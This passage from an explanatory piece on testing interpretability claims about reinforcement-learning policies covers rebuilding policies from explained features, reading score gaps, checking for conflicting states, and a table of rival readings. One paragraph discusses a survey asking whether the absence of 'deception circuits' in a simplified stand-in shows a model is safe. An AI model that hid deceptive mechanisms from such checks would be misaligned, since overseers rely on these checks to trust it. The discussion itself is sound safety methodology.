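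The SCoBots for Boxing show how hard a gap can be to interpret. One version had no access to colours, speeds or earlier positions and scored 69.0, while the version that had them all scored 97.1, a scaled gap of 0.29. The better agent may have used earlier positions to see which way the other boxer was moving, but the scores are also compatible with the weaker agent having learned a worse strategy from features that would have been enough.

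A large gap can also come from one omission in an otherwise accurate explanation. If an explanation of the delivery robot omits only the customer signal at the entrance, the rebuilt policy makes half of its deliveries to the wrong customer.

When a test removes the explained features and retrains, a small gap between the new network and the original can make a correct explanation look wrong. The new network may be using redundant information that the original did not use, as with the film review. Cai and colleagues point out that it may also be using relevant features that the original failed to learn because it underfitted.

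Besides training the same kind of student on all the features, a tester can search the original's record for states where the explained features match but the actions differ, like the crossings where it acted differently at the same light. Even one such conflict shows that the explained features are not sufficient, however the student was trained. If the record contains many near-identical states and no conflicts, any mismatch more likely comes from the student. This search works best with a few coarse features, because exact matches are rare among continuous ones. For a policy that chooses at random, the tester should compare action probabilities instead of single actions.

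### When sufficiency is the right question

Most of these objections assume that the tester cares about the original policy, but someone who plans to replace it may not. If an engineer wants a Pong agent that tracks the ball, the retrained SCoBot meets that need, and the old agent's shortcut is a reason to switch. Someone who wants to know which sensors a robot can do without may not care about the original policy either. Both need to know whether some policy can do the job with the chosen features, and a rebuilding test checks this directly.

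Nanda and colleagues proposed a broader version of this defence in 2025. Their pragmatic view is that researchers should choose test tasks on which success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* replies that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out mechanisms that would pass the test but fail at that goal.

The reply limits the defence but doesn't refute it. The policy that follows the light would be a poor replacement at the crossings, because it drives into braking cars. Neither its 99% agreement with the original nor its equal return would reveal this. A replacement therefore needs its own tests in rare and unfamiliar states, regardless of what the original did there.

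The defence also doesn't cover claims about an original that stays in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, asks whether a model is safe if researchers find no "deception circuits" in a simplified stand-in for it. If the stand-in only reproduces the model's behaviour, its circuits may differ from the model's, so finding no deception circuits in the stand-in proves little about the model. The survey suggests treating the stand-in's features as a hypothesis about causes in the original and testing whether the two correspond.

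### Outcomes and further tests

Each result in the table has an obvious interpretation and a rival one, and the last column gives a test that can help tell them apart.

| Outcome | Obvious reading | Rival reading | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement overall | The original uses the explained features | It uses other features that go along with them | Change each feature separately in the original, and report agreement where the features conflict |
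| Equal return | Both policies work the same way | The task has several good policies | Train a student to copy the original from the explained features, and measure agreement |
| Small gap from a short list | These features are special | Almost any list of that length would do | Rebuild on random lists of the same length |
| Match on familiar data | Both policies follow the same rule | Their rules differ elsewhere | Run both in variations that break correlations |
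| Rebuilt policy scores higher | The list keeps what matters | The list omits something that makes the original worse | Compare actions in states where the original does badly |
| Large gap | The list omits something the original uses | The student is too weak or learned badly | Train the same student on all features, and look for conflicting states |
| Original fails when a feature is hidden | It depends on that feature | The altered input is unfamiliar | Give the feature a realistic value that no longer fits the others |
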